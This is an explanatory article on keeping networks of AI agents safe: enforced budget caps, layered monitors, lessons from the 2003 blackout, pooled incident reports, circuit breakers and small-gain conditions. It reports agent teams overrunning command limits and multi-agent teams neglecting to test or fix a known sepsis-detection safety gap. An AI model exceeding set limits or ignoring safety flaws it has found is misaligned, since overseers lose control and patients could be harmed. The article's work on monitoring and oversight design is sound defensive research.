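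Polling 400 agents takes little effort in a large network, but operators may learn of a change only at the next poll. They also need a complete list of agents, which nobody has when many companies are involved. Companies can protect their privacy by adding noise to their reports. Before each report, the company tosses a coin. On heads it reports the agent's true choice, and on tails it reports the result of a second toss. The operator can correct the total for the coin tosses, but needs 1,600 readings instead of 400 for the same margin of error.

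### Totals with one owner

A margin of 5 points does not help enforce an exact cap. Heng proves that agents that each check only their own spending cannot protect a shared budget. With 10 units left, for example, two agents can each make a valid payment of 6. The simplest remedy is to have one program control the total and refuse any payment that would push it over the cap.

Heng tested this with teams of three GPT-6 Sol agents: a planner, an executor that ran commands, and a verifier. Each team could run at most 20 commands in total. Heng tested each arrangement five times.

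| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Median number of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 70 |
| Team that could see the live count | 4 of 5 | 29 |
| Software refused any command after the 20th | 0 of 5 | 20 |

Five runs on one task with one model are a small sample, and four violations in five runs are compatible with a true rate from 28% to 99%. The finding of zero violations under enforcement needs less statistical support, because a team cannot exceed a limit that software enforces correctly. Enforcement also did not lower the average task score, which was 0.874, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams.

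In an earlier version of the experiment, enforcement went wrong because the software counted entries in an internal ledger, while the limit applied to commands. Teams ran between 22 and 67 commands, and the software made no difference to how many runs passed.

Each agent must wait for the owner's approval before it spends, and the owner can see what each one spends. If the owner stops working, operators must either halt all spending or leave the cap unprotected. They can avoid this by dividing the budget among the agents in advance. When Heng allotted 14 commands to the executor and 6 to the verifier, none of five runs exceeded the limit. But an agent that runs out cannot use another's leftover share.

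The owner may also have to keep watching after it approves an action. In a simulated telephone company, Heng silently reversed changes that agents had already completed. When the software checked actions only as the agents took them, the agents scored 0.07 out of 1 on average. When it also watched for reversals and sent the agents one notice, they redid the change in all 15 runs and scored 1.00. Heng caused the reversals deliberately, so the experiment does not show how common they are.

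### An owner for the final check

Some properties of a whole system have to be tested, and a team may not assign anyone to test them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000, but no program could do both on the test data.

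The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. Teams running on Mythos Preview scored 59 points lower than a single agent on the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most 5 for two older or smaller models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other four models. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will do on another.

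Teams tested the complete program on real data less often than single agents did. When an agent in a team discovered that the program was missing sepsis cases, the team was also less likely than a single agent to try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. They tried several arrangements to counter it. The table shows each arrangement's average gain in safety score over the basic team across all five models.

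| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis (points) | Gain on news (points) | Part of the sepsis gain linked to testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 | 74% |
| Safety lead: one coder answers for the whole program and may change any file | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Safety document: the manager first writes safety requirements for the whole program | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
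| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |

The lead and the document together were the most reliable arrangement, although they only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. On the sepsis task with Mythos Preview, the lead and the group chat each restored the checking that single agents did. The document did not restore this checking and probably helped by making the agents more cautious.

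Reviews by separate agents, fellow coders or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either, nor did telling coders to report concerns to the manager.

Srinivasan and colleagues observed the checking but did not control it, so the last column does not prove that more checking caused the gains. On the news task, checking accounted for much less of the improvement. Safety and the business goal conflicted, so a higher safety score also meant a worse business result. All the agents ran on Claude models, and teams of agents on other models may behave differently.

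Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, suggest a formal safeguard against depending on one agent. Designers divide control over a series of decisions so that, whenever harm occurs, at least k agents each had a chance to prevent it on their own. If any division achieves this, so does one that uses only k agents, and a fast algorithm can find it. But agents with the power to prevent harm may not use it. The coders in the sepsis teams shared a workspace and could edit files, yet they often didn't fix problems in the complete program.

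### Layers of monitors

One monitor that reads everything from 10,000 agents would be expensive to run. Operators can instead use 100 regional monitors, each covering 100 agents and sending a summary to a central monitor. The central monitor then reads only 100 summaries, but information from the agents takes two reporting intervals to reach it.

The summaries must include whatever the central monitor needs to make its decisions. In an example from Heng, a summary shows only whether any of a budget is left. The central monitor then cannot distinguish 10 remaining units from 1, so it can safely approve only requests for a single unit. More detail reduces privacy. For example, the central monitor needs individual case numbers to find customers who are circling between three support departments.

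### The 2003 blackout

North America's electricity grid already had layered monitoring when a power failure on 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada*, 2003). The task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs what each operator knew. An operator balanced supply and demand in each of about 140 control areas, and 18 reliability coordinators above them had a wider view. The blackout began in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the control area and MISO was its coordinator. American Electric Power (AEP) ran the area to the south, with PJM as its coordinator.

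Just before 15:05, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. Then a FirstEnergy transmission line carrying only 44% of its rated load touched a tree and shut off. The remaining lines all stayed within their normal ratings, so checking each one separately would have found no overload. But the grid was no longer safe, because losing one particular line would now push another past its emergency limit. The line whose loss posed this risk hit a tree at 15:32, and a third line did so at 15:41.

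| Operator | What it could see | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | readings from its own lines, but no alarms after about 14:14 | the failure of its alarms, and for a long time the loss of its lines |
| MISO | signals from FirstEnergy's switches | which lines had failed, because its software did not connect the switches to the lines |
| AEP | its own end of a line it shared with FirstEnergy, which shut off briefly at 14:27 | the loss of the second line at 15:32 |
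| PJM | an overload on the shared line at about 15:35 | the loss of the second line three minutes earlier |

Nobody had a working view of all the lines together, although FirstEnergy's computers kept sending accurate data to the other operators. MISO had software that could have combined the data, but it was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began spreading rapidly across the grid. An analyst had switched off its automatic updates to fix an error and forgotten to switch them back on. Then a line failed in PJM's territory, and the software could not produce a result because MISO did not automatically receive that line's status.

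FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well. When AEP phoned about the shared line, they replied that they had seen no problem. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed but did not tell the control room. A backup server had taken over the alarm program, but the program was already stuck, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. A backup for a network monitor could fail in the same way if it copies the original's faulty state. People running agent networks can guard against a monitor failing unnoticed by regularly planting a harmless error and checking that an alarm follows.

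Better information alone would not have been enough, because MISO lacked clear authority over FirstEnergy and the two coordinators had no joint procedure for a problem that one saw in the other's area. MISO later completed its analysis software and put it into full operation. The task force also called for mandatory reliability standards, a stronger and more independent standards body, and better training for operators, as ACHR News reported in *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). The US Congress provided for mandatory standards in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

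### Reports from several organisations

Whether anyone can impose such oversight on AI agents depends on who governs them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. A company that runs every agent can require any monitoring it wants. Companies that share a platform have to agree on rules. On the open internet, no central authority can require anything, so incident reports may be the only source of information about the whole network.

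Pooled reports can reveal a fault that no single company would notice. Suppose ten companies each see about four unexplained refunds a week, with a standard deviation of about two. If a shared fault raises the average to six, no company has much reason for concern. But the total rises from 40 to 60, an increase of more than three standard deviations.

Companies can calculate this total without revealing their individual numbers. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one company adds to its report and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel out in the total. But if one company fails to report, the random numbers it shared with the others don't cancel, and the total is useless until the others correct for them. The total also does not show where the fault started, and weekly totals come too late to stop an error that spreads within an hour.

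### Changes that make local checks more reliable

The following changes weaken the dependence between agents, so that local monitors miss less.

| Change | Quantity it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer or weaker links | row sums of the influence matrix, and the reproduction number | agents learn less from one another |
| A fixed sending budget for each agent | the reproduction number, however many links there are | correct information spreads less too |
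| Independent answers before discussion | influence on the first answers | an extra model call per agent, and a wait for the slowest |
| Varied models | correlation between errors | lower accuracy if the added models are weaker |
| Circuit breakers | the time an agent in error keeps sending | false alarms interrupt useful work |

Weaker links can greatly reduce the radius that monitors need. If every row of the influence matrix adds up to 0.95, as in the earlier response test, a monitor needs a radius of 89 to keep its error within one point. If the software then hides the neighbours' messages in a random half of each agent's decisions, every influence is halved, each row adds up to 0.475, and a radius of 6 is enough.

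The same change can prevent a group from locking in to an option its agents disfavour. In the fully connected example with a coupling of 2 and a bias of 0.1, the group could settle with 96.5% of its agents on B. If agents make half their decisions without seeing the others, the only stable outcome has about 76% on A. However, the group can then no longer sustain its earlier 98.7% consensus on A, which would be a serious problem if the agents had to agree on something like a file format.

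Removing links has a similar effect, but it leaves agents with fewer opinions to compare. If each agent is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of an agent and four neighbours is right 76% of the time. With two neighbours, this falls to 72%. Operators should measure the influences again after removing links, because agents may pay more attention to each remaining neighbour.

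Asking agents to record an answer before they read anyone else's gives operators a baseline. If the agents have had no earlier contact, they cannot have influenced one another's first answers, so any dependence between those answers must come from a common cause. Comparing first and final answers shows how much the discussion changed them. The first answers also preserve early disagreement that debate would remove.

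A circuit breaker automatically cuts an agent's links or pauses its work when a warning sign appears. Suppose an error has a reproduction number of 1.2, which gives it a 31% chance of causing a large outbreak. If circuit breakers halve the time that agents in error keep sending, the reproduction number falls to 0.6. Large outbreaks then stop, and the average outbreak involves 2.5 agents.

Circuit breakers can also spread a failure, as they did in the 2003 blackout. Automatic protection shut down lines and generators, which put more load on the rest of the grid. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, an investigator says that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customer demand in northern Ohio would probably have kept the failure local. Similarly, if software pauses an overloaded agent and passes its jobs to its neighbours, they may become overloaded too, so the circuit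 breaker should also hold back new jobs.

### When local safety guarantees combine

Parts of a system that are safe separately may be unsafe together, because each can make the other's problem worse. Engineers use small-gain conditions to rule this out. Suppose that a billing team's backlog is at most one hour plus half the refund team's backlog. The refund team's backlog is at most one hour plus 1.5 times the billing team's. If x and y are the two backlogs in hours, then

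$$x \le 1 + 0.5\,y, \qquad y \le 1 + 1.5\,x$$

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives x ≤ 1.5 + 0.75x, so x is at most 6 and y at most 10. The factors 0.5 and 1.5 are the gains. Their product, 0.75, is below 1, so a delay shrinks each time it goes around the loop and the backlogs stay limited. If the product were 1 or more, these inequalities would not limit the backlogs.

Wang, Liu and Jiang (November 2026) proved a theorem of this kind for safety limits in *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*. Each limit has an indicator that is positive when the system is within the limit and negative when it is beyond it. Designers work out how far each indicator can fall, given the other indicators and any outside disturbances. If a violation would shrink on its way around every loop of influence, then violations anywhere in the system stay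 within a bound that depends on the starting state and the disturbances.

The condition applies only to negative values, so parts of the system can influence one another strongly as long as they are all within their limits. This suits controllers that act only when there is danger. Wang and colleagues apply the theorem to mobile robots that push away from obstacles and one another only when they get too close. Earlier experiments had shown that this works, but Wang and colleagues found no proof that it is safe under disturbances. Such a controller can still fail with the wrong settings, and they give examples.

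If every gain in a network of AI agents is below 1, violations shrink around every loop, so the condition is met and each team needs to check only its own links. Each gain must allow for all neighbours acting at once. For example, if four neighbours can each add half of their own violation, together they can add up to twice the largest of those violations, so the gain is 2.

The main difficulty is that a gain has to hold in every case, but tests on language models show only how they usually behave. Software can enforce some gains, for example by limiting how many tasks one team may pass to another in an hour. It is much harder to guarantee a limit on how far a persuasive message can change an agent's answer.
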